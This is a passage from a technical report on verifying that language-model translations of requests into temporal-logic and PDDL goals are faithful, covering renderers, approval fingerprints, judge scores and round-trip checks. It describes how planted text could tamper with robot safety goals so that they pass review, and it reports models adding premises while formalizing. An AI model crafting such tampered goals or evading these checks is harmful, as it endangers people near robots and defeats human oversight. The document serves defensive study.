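The sign ≡ means the two goals accept the same traces. If one goal accepts a trace that the other rejects, their sentences must therefore differ. Equivalent goals may share a sentence, because it doesn't matter which one the solver receives.

A renderer can look thorough and still lack this property. *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026) presents a dataset of more than 200,000 triplets from 13 fields, such as robotics and medical devices. Each triplet contains an LTL formula, a sentence in Intermediate Technical Language, and a fluent English description. A program writes the intermediate sentence by walking through the formula's tree and looking up a template for each operator.

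Quansah and colleagues prove that the mapping is total, meaning that every formula in their version of LTL gets a sentence. This holds because every name has a text and every rule joins finished texts into a longer one. Totality doesn't guarantee that the sentence conveys what the formula means, since a program that printed "OK" for every formula would also be total.

The printed rules turn `G A` into "Always, A" and `A ∨ B` into "A or B", without brackets, so `G(light ∨ horn)` and `(G light) ∨ horn` both become "Always, light or horn". However, sounding the horn once at the start satisfies only the second formula.

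The same rules would also hide a dangerous change to the cold-room goal:

- Original: `F delivered ∧ G(occupied → ¬in_cold_room)`
- Tampered: `F(delivered ∧ G(occupied → ¬in_cold_room))`

Both formulas become "Eventually, delivered and Always, if occupied, then not in_cold_room". In the tampered version, the safety rule has to hold only from the moment of delivery, so the robot may carry the crate through the occupied cold room on its way to the dock. A reviewer could read the sentence carefully and still miss the change.

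Some collisions are harmless. "If a, then b or c" could stand for `(a → b) ∨ c` or `a → (b ∨ c)`, which are equivalent. The two corresponding readings of "if a, then b and c" are not equivalent.

Translators often misplace brackets even when there is no attack. Quansah and colleagues examined 100 wrong formulas that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model had written from English, and 41 of them had an operator covering too much or too little of the formula. A renderer that omits brackets can hide this kind of error. Unclear grouping also explains the one wrong formula that Ye and Yin's panel accepted.

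A parser P that recovers an equivalent formula from every sentence guarantees the property, because if R(φ) = R(ψ), then φ ≡ P(R(φ)) = P(R(ψ)) ≡ ψ. Quansah and colleagues built such a parser and used the Spot library to compare the recovered formulas with the originals. But if two different goals produce the same string, the parser can return only one formula, so the check must fail for at least one of the goals unless the working version of the rules adds brackets. The paper mentions that explicit brackets are possible, and one short example has them, but the long examples don't.

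Brackets are the simplest repair. Naming the moment also works and reads more naturally:

| Method | `G(light ∨ horn)` | `(G light) ∨ horn` |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | Always, light or horn | Always, light or horn |
| Brackets | Always, (light or horn) | (Always, light) or (horn) |
| Naming the moment | At every moment, the light is on at that moment or the horn is sounding at that moment. | At every moment, the light is on at that moment, or the horn is sounding at the first moment. |

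With several time operators inside one another, "that moment" becomes unclear too, and the program would have to number the moments. Indentation copes better with nesting, because the layout follows the tree. `G(light ∨ horn)` becomes:

- At every moment, at least one of these is true:
  - The light is on.
  - The horn is sounding.

`(G light) ∨ horn` becomes:

- At least one of these is true:
  - The light is on at every moment.
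  - The horn is sounding at the first moment.

A renderer can give different goals different sentences and still get their meanings wrong. One that printed "always" for F and "eventually" for G would pass the test, and it would also pass the round trip if the parser had the same error. An expert therefore has to check that each English phrase matches the symbol's definition in the solver. "Until" needs particular care because its definition varies, as in Ye and Yin's drone example. The expert has to check about a dozen phrases once, whereas a language model's output would need checking every time.

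### Objections to fixed rules

Mathematicians face a similar problem. Language models now translate theorems into formal languages, and a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is valid, but not that the formal theorem is the one the mathematician meant. *Symbolic Informalization* (Ranta, June 2026) describes Informath, a program that uses rules to translate the formal version back into ordinary mathematical prose. The paper answers three objections that Albert Jiang, Wenda Li and Mateja Jamnik raised in 2024: such tools produce rigid text, are hard to build, and need to be rebuilt for every formal language.

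Informath uses common formats so that it doesn't need a separate translator for every pair of proof system and natural language. Other software first converts statements from Agda, Lean or Rocq into one minimal logical language, Dedukti. A shared grammar then produces English, French, German or Swedish. This design needs seven converters and a link between Dedukti and the grammar, instead of twelve translators. Ranta admits that the conversion to Dedukti often makes statements so long and complex that the prose gets worse. For a textbook on homotopy type theory, a researcher ended up converting the code by hand. The specification languages in this report are much closer to each other. STL mostly adds time windows to LTL's operators, so one tree format could serve both.

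Ranta reduces the effort by using an existing library that covers the basic grammar of about 40 languages. Most users only need to write a symbol table, which matches each formal name to a phrase. Even so, Informath has about 200 grammar rules and 4,000 words. Temporal logic needs far fewer rules, and the mapping in VERIFY has 15.

The hardest objection to answer is that fixed rules produce rigid text. Informath generates many correct versions of a statement, often thousands, and ranks them. It can, for example, shorten "n is even or n is odd" to "n is even or odd". The ranking penalises long sentences, deep nesting and sentences with more than one parse. Ranta suggests that a language model could do the ranking, and since every candidate comes from the rules, the model couldn't introduce a false statement.

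This is probably the safest way to use a model for style, but planted text might still steer it toward the version that people are most likely to misread. Even simple sentences can be ambiguous. Readers whom Ranta asked disagreed about whether "every number is not even" means that no number is even or that not all numbers are. Similarly, if a PDDL goal is rendered as "every crate is not at dock B", it could mean that no crate is at dock B or that at least one is elsewhere. Informath avoids generating such sentences.

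A renderer for temporal logic must be stricter about ambiguity than one for mathematics. "For all numbers x, x is even or x is odd" is ambiguous, but the wrong grouping leaves the last x undefined, so a type checker can discard it. LTL has no such variables, so both groupings of "always, light or horn" are valid goals, and nothing in the logic shows which one is meant. Ranta's use of "either … or" and "both … and" to mark grouping is therefore more useful here than the techniques for shortening sentences.

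Stiff text can also reveal mistakes. In one of Ye and Yin's sessions, a weak translator joined a condition to itself, `fan_running ∧ fan_running`, and the back-translation repeated the same phrase on both sides of "and". A more fluent writer would have merged the two and hidden the mistake. Clumsy sentences seem acceptable for a goal of one or two lines.

### Writing the sentence first

Fixed rules can also translate English into formulas. NASA's *FRET* lets users write requirements in FRETish, the restricted English that ARTEMIS also uses, and chooses a template for each formula based on the fields of the sentence. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes how the tool also explains the exact meaning of each requirement in English and in a diagram, and lets users simulate the formula to check that it captures what they meant.

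Each sentence produces only one formula, so two goals with different meanings can't share a sentence. This suggests a different pipeline: the language model writes a FRETish sentence, the reviewer approves it, and the template program produces φ from the approved text. Planted text could still change the sentence, but it couldn't pair the approved sentence with a different formula.

The disadvantage is that every goal has to fit a template. Readers also have to learn that "upon" and "whenever" mean different things in FRETish, so FRET's additional explanations and simulations are useful.

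### What rules leave open

#### The glossary

The rules for operators don't cover names. A misleading name can affect a language model's output but not a renderer's, because the renderer prints the glossary's phrase for that name. If the glossary's phrase is false, the rendered sentence will be false too.

A careless entry can also give two different goals the same sentence. Ranta's symbol tables let an entry leave out part of an expression, which is convenient in mathematics when the detail is obvious. But if a warehouse glossary rendered `(at crate1 dock-b)` as "crate 1 is delivered", a delivery to dock C would read the same. A program can check that every entry mentions all its objects and that no two entries have the same wording, but it can't check whether `near` means that a person is within 1.5 metres.

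Ranta proposes that a language model could draft the symbol table if someone checks it independently. This seems reasonable for a warehouse with a few dozen names. A person who knows the robot's software can check the list once, and the operator can store it where the translators cannot change it.

#### What makes a PDDL predicate true

Even a correct phrase can mislead in PDDL, because a predicate is true whenever the starting state or an action makes it true. Normally, only unloading crate 1 at dock B would add `(at crate1 dock-b)`. Suppose an attacker edits the domain file so that printing a shipping label adds it too. The planner could then satisfy the goal by printing a label instead of moving the crate, and the renderer would still correctly translate the goal as "crate 1 is at dock B".

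A renderer could list the actions that can make each part of the goal true. The reviewer would then read that crate 1 counts as being at dock B after the robot unloads it there or prints its label, and the label printing is odd enough to attract attention. The list gets longer as the domain grows, but it is much shorter than an English version of every action.

#### Long formulas

Nested formulas produce text that is very hard to follow. In one VERIFY example, about an automated car, the rule-generated sentence has more than 150 words and no brackets, and begins "if In the next state, not if q releases p". The dataset's formulas are randomly generated, so they are more tangled than most real goals. But even for a long real goal, brackets and indentation would prevent ambiguity without making the text easy to understand.

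Splitting the goal at its top-level "and" operators and numbering the parts helps, because each part must hold regardless of the others. The list should begin with "All of the following must be true". Splitting below the top level is riskier because the parts may depend on a shared "if" or "always".

#### Polishing the text

A language model can make the stiff prose more fluent, but this brings back the risk of error that the rules removed. Quansah and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write the fluent descriptions in their dataset. The model received the formula, the rule-made sentence and the name of a field, and had to invent a meaning for each letter in the formula. The researchers found errors in fewer than 1% of 10,000 descriptions, and a second model, Llama 3.3, judged more than 97% of a larger sample correct. They note that the two models may miss the same errors.

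The car example suggests that these figures are optimistic. The fluent version has 56 words, about a third of the original length, and mentions "redundant navigation checks". None of the eight statements that the model had defined for this formula concerns such checks. No one had planted any text, so the model invented this detail while making a very complicated sentence readable.

### Rendering the goal that the solver receives

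A rendered sentence can be accurate and still not describe the goal that runs, if software changes the goal after the renderer has read it. Suppose the solver counts time in tenths of a second, so a conversion program should turn 600 seconds into 6,000 steps. If the program passes on 600 unchanged, the stopping rule ends after one minute, although the reviewer approved ten. The renderer should therefore read the converted formula and the step length. It would then write "60 seconds", and the reviewer could see the mistake.

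Some solvers turn the formula into an automaton or a large set of equations that nobody could review. In that case, the renderer should read the last version that is still a formula, and only fixed program code should process it afterwards.

Language models are the main concern at this stage. If a planner can't solve a problem, many systems send the problem back to a model for repair. That model may have read the planted text, and the repaired version may be easier to solve because it lacks a safety rule, so an earlier approval shouldn't cover the repaired goal.

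A fingerprint can ensure that the solver runs the goal the reviewer approved. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 computes this short code from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The system first writes the goal in a standard form, so that spacing and number formats don't affect the fingerprint. It then computes the fingerprint, renders the same standard form as text for the reviewer, and records the approval with the fingerprint. Just before the solver starts, a program computes the fingerprint again and blocks the run if it doesn't match the recorded one.

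No published system seems to do this for LTL, STL or PDDL goals, but two papers from autumn 2026 test the idea on AI agents that send messages or make payments. The papers address attacks that either get a harmful action approved by describing it as harmless or change an action after it has been approved.

#### Approval tied to a fingerprint

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, present a system called ASU, published in October. A gateway on a separate machine receives each action that the agent proposes and handles it in five steps:

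1. It converts the action into a standard record with the tool, every argument and every recipient.
2. It computes a SHA-256 fingerprint of the record.
3. It creates an approval card from the record. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The user's phone signs a message that includes the fingerprint.
5. The gateway runs the record it stored, and if the agent submits altered arguments, it refuses.

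ASU's designers require that different records always produce different cards, a stricter version of the no-shared-sentence property. They check this with automated tests on the code. A formal analysis of the approval procedure confirmed the expected result for all 53 statements about ASU and several weaker designs, but it assumes that no two records share a card.

Some of the card's rules would also suit formal goals. The card makes invisible characters visible and confines names chosen by the agent to a separate section, so they can't be mistaken for trusted labels. A goal renderer could treat names from an editable domain file the same way.

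Standard number formats matter too. Kodathala and colleagues also examined an approval system from Microsoft and found that a checker written in another programming language would compute a different fingerprint for three of five sample decimals. The system would then refuse a legitimate action, which is safe but annoying. This could happen often with STL goals because they contain many decimals, such as a distance of 1.5 metres.

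#### Approval in the browser

In *The Verifiable Action Card* (September 2026), Irshad, Mughees and colleagues built a similar safeguard for an AI agent that operates a web browser, and they also call the approval message a card. A program reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form that the browser is about to submit, instead of relying on the button's label. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't alter it, and "Deny" is the default. When the browser sends the form, the program compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones.

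This comparison covers only the most important fields, which is sensible for a payment. But any symbol in a formula can matter, so the fingerprint has to cover the whole goal.

#### Results with simulated reviewers

Neither paper tested people. The table shows how often attacks got through when the approver read a description supplied by the agent or the page, and when it read one that trusted code built from the real action.

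| Test | Approver | Description from agent or page | Description from the real action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala and colleagues | Program that compares what it is shown with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Kodathala and colleagues | Program that trusts the agent's words wherever they appear | 54% | 54% |
| Kodathala and colleagues | 15 language models | 70% | 2% |
| Irshad and colleagues | Program that follows fixed rules | 72% | 0% |

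The remaining 3% in the first row were actions that the system allowed without asking anyone. The second row shows the risk of displaying a model's explanation next to the rule-made text, as Bayat and colleagues do. ASU's card was accurate, but it also contained the agent's explanation, so an approver who relied on that explanation was no better off. Removing the explanation cut the success rate to 5%. The 15 language models hardly reacted to the explanation when they had the card, so the danger depends on the reader. A warehouse could leave the explanation out.

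The language models also refused 16% of harmless actions when they saw the card, but none when they saw only the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these refusals, and 88 of the 103 mentioned it. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The models were least reliable when an altered value looked plausible, but they still caught 88% of those attacks. The closest equivalent in the warehouse is a delivery to dock C instead of dock B.

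Showing only part of the action was less safe. With a simulated approver that sometimes overlooked details, attacks succeeded 20% of the time when the card showed only the payee and the amount, but 6% of the time with the full card. A summary of a formal goal would probably have the same weakness, especially if it left out conditions and time limits.

The simulated user in the browser study refused every action that the card marked as high risk, so the 0% result doesn't show that people would heed the warning. The card also didn't expose every attack. When a page changed the recipient after approval, the card had shown the payee that the user named, and only the comparison at the moment of sending stopped the payment. With no safeguard, 78% of attacks succeeded, so an ordinary confirmation message barely helped. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any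 check.

The risk flags worked partly because a program can easily check whether the user's instruction names a recipient or an amount. A program can't detect a missing safety clause this way, because there is nothing to look up.

Binding the approval to a particular action gave clearer results. In the scripted tests, changing the action after approval always succeeded without binding and never succeeded with ASU. This part of the protection doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads.

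#### What the fingerprint should cover

For a formal goal, the fingerprint should cover the glossary and the time step as well as the formula, since a change to any of them can make the approved sentence false. In PDDL, it should also cover the domain file. It should not cover the starting state, which changes whenever the robot moves or someone enters a room, because most approvals would then expire before the solver could use them. With the starting state left out, an attacker who can falsify reports of the robot's surroundings would remain a threat.

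Including the domain file also has a drawback. Every correction to the file cancels existing approvals, even if it is unrelated to the goal, and the reviewer has to approve the same sentences again. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who received many requests in a row. Even with limits on the number of requests, the approver accepted a harmful action 45% to 60% of the time. A warehouse that edits its domain file several times a day would do better to collect the changes and release them together.

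## Automatic checks that compare the request with its back-translation

A busy warehouse might issue 1,000 requests a day, and few people would read 1,000 back-translations carefully. Software can instead compare the request x with the back-translation B(φ). Both are in English, so this usually requires a language model as a judge. Software can also make a round trip by translating B(φ) back into a formula and using a solver to test whether that formula is equivalent to φ.

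The solver gives an exact answer, while the judge gives an opinion. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains that no program can settle whether a formula matches a request, because only the user knows which behaviours the request was meant to allow. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey published in October, still lists checking meaning as an open challenge. Yet the judge's inexact comparison is more useful against tampering, because the round trip never checks against the request.

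### A suspicion score for each translation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, published in August, added a layer to the forward translator that either passes a formula on to the planner or withholds it. The layer needs only the request and the finished formula, so it works with any translator. It scores each formula in three steps:

1. GPT-5.2, as the back-translator, turns φ into an English sentence without reading the request.
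2. GPT-5.4, as the judge, compares this sentence with the request. It gives four ratings from 0 to 100, for logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning.
3. A program averages the ratings and divides by 100 to get the agreement, A(x, B(φ)). The score is S_bt = 1 − A(x, B(φ)), so a high score means a suspicious formula.

A formula that doesn't parse gets the maximum score of 1.

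In one of the paper's examples, the instruction is that if `prop_1` holds, `prop_2` must hold throughout a window from 3 to 12 time units. The correct formula is `G(prop_1 → G[3,12] prop_2)`, but the translator wrote `G[3,12](prop_1 → prop_2)`, which counts the window from the start of the job. This is the same kind of error as in the tampered beacon rule. The judge's ratings of 95, 70, 40 and 68 gave a score of 0.318, and the layer withheld the formula. A correct formula in another example scored 0.045.

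Averaging can hide a serious error. If the judge gave 0 for time constraints and 100 for everything else, the score would be only 0.25. Under its instructions, the judge also gives 100 for time constraints when neither sentence contains any. Swapping G for F in the cold-room goal, which has no time limits, could therefore affect only three of the four ratings.

The layer also measures how consistent the translator is by running it five times on the same request and grouping the formulas that mean the same thing. The second score is S_sc = 1 − (size of the largest group)/5, so it is 0.2 if four of the five formulas agree. The combined score is the average of S_bt and S_sc.

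### Where to set the threshold

To decide which scores are low enough, Wang and colleagues use a method called conformal risk control. The operator of the system first chooses a budget, α, for the share of all requests that may end in a wrong formula being accepted. The layer then scores n calibration examples, for which the correct formulas are available. It picks the highest threshold that satisfies

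(N + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where N is the number of wrong calibration formulas that the threshold would accept. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next request, whose formula may also be wrong.

With 200 calibration examples and a budget of 10%, N + 1 can be at most 20.1, so N can be at most 19. The layer can raise the threshold as long as it accepts no more than 19 wrong formulas. If several formulas have the same score, it must accept or withhold them together.

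The guarantee assumes that the new request and the 200 calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that any of these 201 cases was equally likely to be the new one. If each case in turn were treated as the new request, the layer would accept a wrong formula for at most 20 of them. The chance that it accepts a wrong formula for the actual new request is therefore at most 20/201, or just under 10%.

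This is an average, and individual batches of requests can exceed it. It is also a share of all requests, including those the layer withholds, so the share of wrong formulas among the accepted ones can be much higher. On STL instructions, the layer accepted 34.7% of formulas at a 10% budget. If it used the whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas were wrong. That would still be an improvement on the translator alone, which got about 47% of its formulas wrong.

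With 200 examples, a 1% budget allows one accepted error, and below about 0.5% the layer has to withhold everything. Tied scores can force it to withhold everything at much larger budgets. The consistency score has only five possible values, and roughly 160 of the 600 STL calibration formulas were wrong even though all five translations agreed. These formulas all have a score of 0, so the consistency score alone couldn't meet any budget below 27%.

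### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Wang and colleagues evaluated the suspicion scores with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong formula gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

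The tests covered STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as an object being inside a region. The direct judge in the table is a model that compares the request with the formula rather than with its back-translation.

| Score | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Direct judge | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.892 |
| Consistency of five translations | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
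| Back-translation and consistency combined | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

On STL, back-translation ranked the wrong formula above the correct one in about 37% of pairs, which was no better than the direct judge. It was slightly worse than the direct judge on SpaTiaL and slightly better on LTL. A model that can read formulas apparently gains little from the English version, but a person who can't read them still needs it.

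The combined score did best on all three logics because its two parts catch different errors. Differences among the five translations suggest uncertainty, and on STL 78% of such cases were wrong. When all five agreed, 37.5% were still wrong, and only the back-translation could help find these errors, with an AUROC of 0.600.

SpaTiaL's higher figures don't show that its formulas are easier to check, because the mix of errors was different. A specially trained model with an error rate of about 15% wrote the SpaTiaL formulas, while GPT-5.2 wrote the STL and LTL formulas from 20 examples in its prompt.

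In the LTL results, the judge tended to miss confused operators and wrong scope or nesting. These made up 53% and 42% of the errors on the simplest instructions, which had at most two basic statements. The back-translation score had an AUROC of 0.558 on that group, barely better than chance. It reached 0.803 on instructions with four or more basic statements, where more of the errors involved content. The tampered warehouse goals are short and contain the kinds of errors that the judge ranked least accurately, such as F in place of G or a misplaced bracket.

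On STL, with an error rate of 47% and a budget of 10%, a layer with random scores could accept about 21% of formulas, and one with a perfect ranking about 63%. The actual layer accepted 34.7%, which is closer to the random figure. It accepted 88.9% on SpaTiaL, and on LTL, with all instructions in one calibration set, it accepted none at this budget.

### Why 0.634 can stand beside 99.5%

Ye and Yin's panel, which also compared requests with back-translations, agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases. This test differs in several ways from the one that produced an AUROC of 0.634, so the two results may conflict less than they first appear to.

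One difference between the results is the measure, but it can't explain most of the gap. The 99.5% is based on decisions to accept or reject, while AUROC measures ranking. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts in 62% of Ye and Yin's cases, because 249 of the 400 formulas were right, but its AUROC would be 0.5. The panel's decisions, treated as scores of 0 and 1, still give an AUROC of about 0.995.

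The test cases probably matter most. In the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, 114 instructions appear with conflicting reference formulas, so no judge can tell from the instruction alone which formula will be marked correct. The program that marked the answers also recognised only certain rewritings, such as a changed order of the parts, so it may have marked some equivalent formulas as wrong. For instance, "within three seconds, within two more seconds, p" means the same as "within five seconds, p", but a program that only reorders parts would treat the two as different.

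Experts wrote Ye and Yin's requirements, and other experts reviewed them. In the main test, when a requirement lacked a necessary detail, the judge received a corrected version that supplied it. This removes much of the ambiguity that a judge would face in practice.

The back-translations also differed. Wang and colleagues' back-translator wrote a single plain sentence, while Ye and Yin's parsed the formula into a syntax tree and then described each part, including the scope of nested operators. In one of their back-translations, a window runs from time zero "without being triggered by any event", which directly describes the kind of error in the tampered beacon rule.

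Finally, Ye and Yin used a majority vote of three models (DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3), and fixed rules settled 92 of the 400 cases without any model. The vote alone was probably a minor factor. When Wang and colleagues averaged three of their judge-based scores, the AUROC on STL rose only from 0.634 to 0.656, which suggests the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

A warehouse can't adopt either figure as is. With clear requests and a precise rendering, it should do better than 0.634. But the 151 wrong formulas in Ye and Yin's test weren't designed to get past the panel.

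### When an attacker chooses the case

The 10% guarantee doesn't hold under attack because it depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. An attacker can choose a tampered goal whose back-translation the judge is likely to rate highly. Such a goal isn't a random draw from the translator's ordinary mistakes, so the calculation with 201 cases doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee can fail even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues set a threshold using the STL instructions with the most basic statements and applied it to the middle group. The rate of accepted errors was 15.1%, above the 10% limit.

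They also built a filter that withholds unusual instructions before translation. It represents each instruction as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measures the distance to the most similar instructions in a reference set. The filter cut accepted errors from 12.3% to 7.6% in one test, but made no difference in the test that reached 15.1%. It would do nothing against planted text, because it checks only the instruction, which the attacker in this setting leaves as the user typed it.

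The consistency score could help the attacker. Suppose an honest mistake has a back-translation score of 0.318 and three of the five translations agree, giving a consistency score of 0.4 and a combined score of 0.359. If planted text causes the same wrong formula in all five runs, the consistency score falls to 0 and the combined score to 0.159, so the tampered formula looks more trustworthy than the honest mistake. The layer can help here only if the repeated translations run without the planted text.

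A successful attack might not show up in the statistics either. If an attacker alters ten of 1,000 requests and the layer accepts all ten, the overall rate of accepted errors rises by at most one percentage point. An operator who monitors only that rate would probably attribute the change to chance.

Developers could add tampered goals to the calibration set and choose a separate threshold for them. This would give a guarantee for changes drawn in the same way as the examples, such as random swaps of G and F. The guarantee wouldn't cover a change that an attacker chose because it beats the threshold.

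#### A judge that reads the planted text

Like the back-translator, the judge may read planted text if it shares the translator's conversation or receives retrieved documents. The back-translation can also contain planted text if an attacker puts it in the name of an object in the domain file and the back-translator copies that name. No person reads the back-translation at this point, so text meant to raise the judge's rating doesn't have to look natural.

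Wang and colleagues did not test this. Their judge received two sentences, and the names in the STL and LTL instructions were placeholders such as `prop_1`, so an attacker had no obvious place to insert text. A warehouse could do something similar by giving the judge the output of a rule-based renderer that uses approved phrases for every name.

Even a judge that no one has manipulated can overlook a changed name. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), two models translated logic problems into the proof language Lean, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged doubtful cases. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" with a predicate that meant Max adores the design, and the judge missed the error. A judge could likewise miss a swap between "near" and "visible" in a formula.

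### The round trip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, published in April, tested round trips on Texas law. They took 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules and ran each through three stages:

1. A model translates the rule into a formula.
2. In a fresh call, the model translates the formula into English.
3. In another fresh call, it translates that English into a second formula.

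The solver Z3 then searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. The formulas are in first-order logic, which has no temporal operators, so time appears as a number attached to each statement. Every prompt includes the same list of permitted predicates, because otherwise one formula might use `on_road` and the other `driving_on`, and the solver would treat them as unrelated.

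If the formulas differ, a model reads the original rule, both formulas and the English version, and identifies the first stage that changed the meaning. It then uses the explanation to repair that stage and reruns the later ones. The loop allows three attempts.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether passing was related to meaning by having a smaller language model outside the loop compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted "drift" when this model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory.

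| Rules and model | Passed without repair | Passed after repair | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% | 9.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% | 13.7% | 34.6% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% | 24.2% | 45.5% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 37.5% |

Failing rules drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as passing ones. Some of these ratios are based on very few rules. With Claude on the traffic rules, for example, only 22 rules failed after repair, and three of those drifted. The results before repair are more reliable because more rules failed. Of the 195 failing rules, 24.1% drifted, compared with 15.1% of the 258 passing ones.

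The quality of the repair depended on the diagnosis. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first stage in 83% of diagnoses on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules, and rerunning all three stages worked better than its targeted repairs. The prompt caused much of this, because its instructions were to check the stages in order and stop at the first fault. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 90.7% of traffic rules and 94.7% of wildlife rules passed.

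In a small check by one of the researchers, 13 of the 14 formulas that had passed were faithful to the original rule, and the other had a minor error. But eight of the 11 that had failed were also faithful, so a warehouse that rejected every goal that failed the round trip would reject many good ones. The failures that no repair method fixed often involved exceptions, "and" and "or" in nested conditions, or concepts missing from the list of predicates. The English version sometimes restated an exception as a positive rule, which gave the second formula the opposite meaning.

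*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) describes VERIMED, a system that applies a similar round trip to software requirements. VERIMED also treats several inequivalent formulas for the same requirement as a sign that the requirement is ambiguous. Disagreement between formulas can therefore come from the user's wording as well as from the translator.

### A tampered goal agrees with itself

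The weakness of the round trip is easiest to see in the stopping rule, when planted text has cut its ten minutes to two seconds:

1. The tampered goal is `G[0,2](near → F[0,2] stopped)`.
2. The back-translation is accurate: "During the first two seconds, whenever a person is near, the robot stops within two seconds."
3. A fresh model translates this sentence into `G[0,2](near → F[0,2] stopped)`.
4. The solver reports that the two formulas are equivalent.

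The tampered goal passes because every step after the first worked perfectly. A better back-translator makes it pass more reliably. The repair loop doesn't help, because the parts that reread the original request, its diagnosis and its repair of the first stage, run only when the formulas differ.

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that a round trip can't detect an error that affects both formulas in the same way. If the first translation leaves out a condition, the English version leaves it out too, and so does the second formula. They regard agreement as necessary for a faithful translation but not sufficient. (Even "necessary" is a little strong, since a correct formula fails if one of the later stages goes wrong.)

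In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, models first translated the premises of a problem and then, in a separate stage, wrote a proof. A program compared the premises before and after the proof stage and found that GPT-5 had added 107. DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed anything in the second stage, but some of its premises were already wrong in the first. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated this as the United States winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which was the statement it had to prove. The comparison did not detect this error because it was in both versions.

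A round trip tests the back-translator. Suppose the goal has the two-second window, but the English gives ten minutes, either because planted text misled the back-translator or because it corrected the window without flagging the change. The third stage then writes `G[0,600]`, and the solver finds that this differs from the goal. Comparing the request with the English would miss the discrepancy, since both give ten minutes.

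The round trip tests whether the English matches the goal, and the judge tests whether the English matches the request. If both matches hold, the goal matches the request. The table shows what should happen in several cases, assuming that the checking models work correctly and read no planted text. Its last column covers a third check, which translates the request again.

| What went wrong | Judge compares request and English | Round trip | Fresh translation of the request |
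|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text changed the goal, and the English is accurate | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| Planted text changed the goal, and the English repeats the request | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The goal is right, but the English is wrong | Raises an alarm | Raises an alarm | Raises no alarm |
| Every translation misreads the request in the same way | Detects it if the English is clear | Misses it | Misses it |
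| A false glossary entry that all the models read | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

If a rule-based renderer writes the English, developers can check its rules once, so the round-trip test adds little on each request. Comparing the English with the request is then the important check.

### Translating the untouched request again

The third check skips the back-translation. A forward translator receives the request exactly as the user typed it and an approved glossary, but no retrieved documents, tool outputs or earlier turns. It writes a second formula, φ′, and a solver compares φ′ with φ. For the stopping rule, φ′ would be `G[0,600](near → F[0,2] stopped)`, and the solver would find that φ has a shorter window. It could also produce a separating trace, such as one in which a person approaches after a minute and the robot keeps moving.

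Unlike a judge model, which has to decide whether two sentences match, the solver compares the formulas exactly, so it can't miss a misplaced bracket. The clean translator can still make mistakes, but an attacker who can't write to its context can't choose which ones. No published study appears to have tested this setup against planted text for LTL, STL or PDDL goals.

Honest errors would cause many false alarms. On short robot errands, the two current models that Schön and colleagues tested got 91.0% and 88.5% right. If one wrote φ and the other φ′, they could disagree on up to about 20% of honest requests. A warehouse with 1,000 requests and ten tampered goals could then get as many as 200 false alarms, though the real number would probably be lower because models share some of their errors. The check would also flag nearly all the tampered goals, since it misses one only if the clean translator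 makes the attacker's change by accident.

Repeating the clean translation and taking the most common formula would remove some of the false alarms. Amazon does something similar in Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that tests whether a chatbot's statements follow a company's written policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* describes how the service translates the same text into logic several times and compares the results for equivalence. In Amazon's tests, its soundness exceeded 99%, meaning that it almost never declared an invalid statement valid.

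That figure doesn't apply to manipulated text. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists "No prompt injection protection" as a limitation, because the checks evaluate whatever text they receive. Only the clean context protects against planted text, since repetition removes only random errors.

Some requests make sense only with information that a clean context leaves out. "Take it to the usual dock" requires a record of earlier deliveries, so the clean translator would have to guess or decline. For simple requests that the clean translator can handle, the best solution is probably to run φ′ and discard φ. Comparing the two is useful when the documents legitimately add something, such as a site rule that robots must slow down near the doors. The solver will then report a difference, and someone has to decide whether the extra rule belongs in φ.

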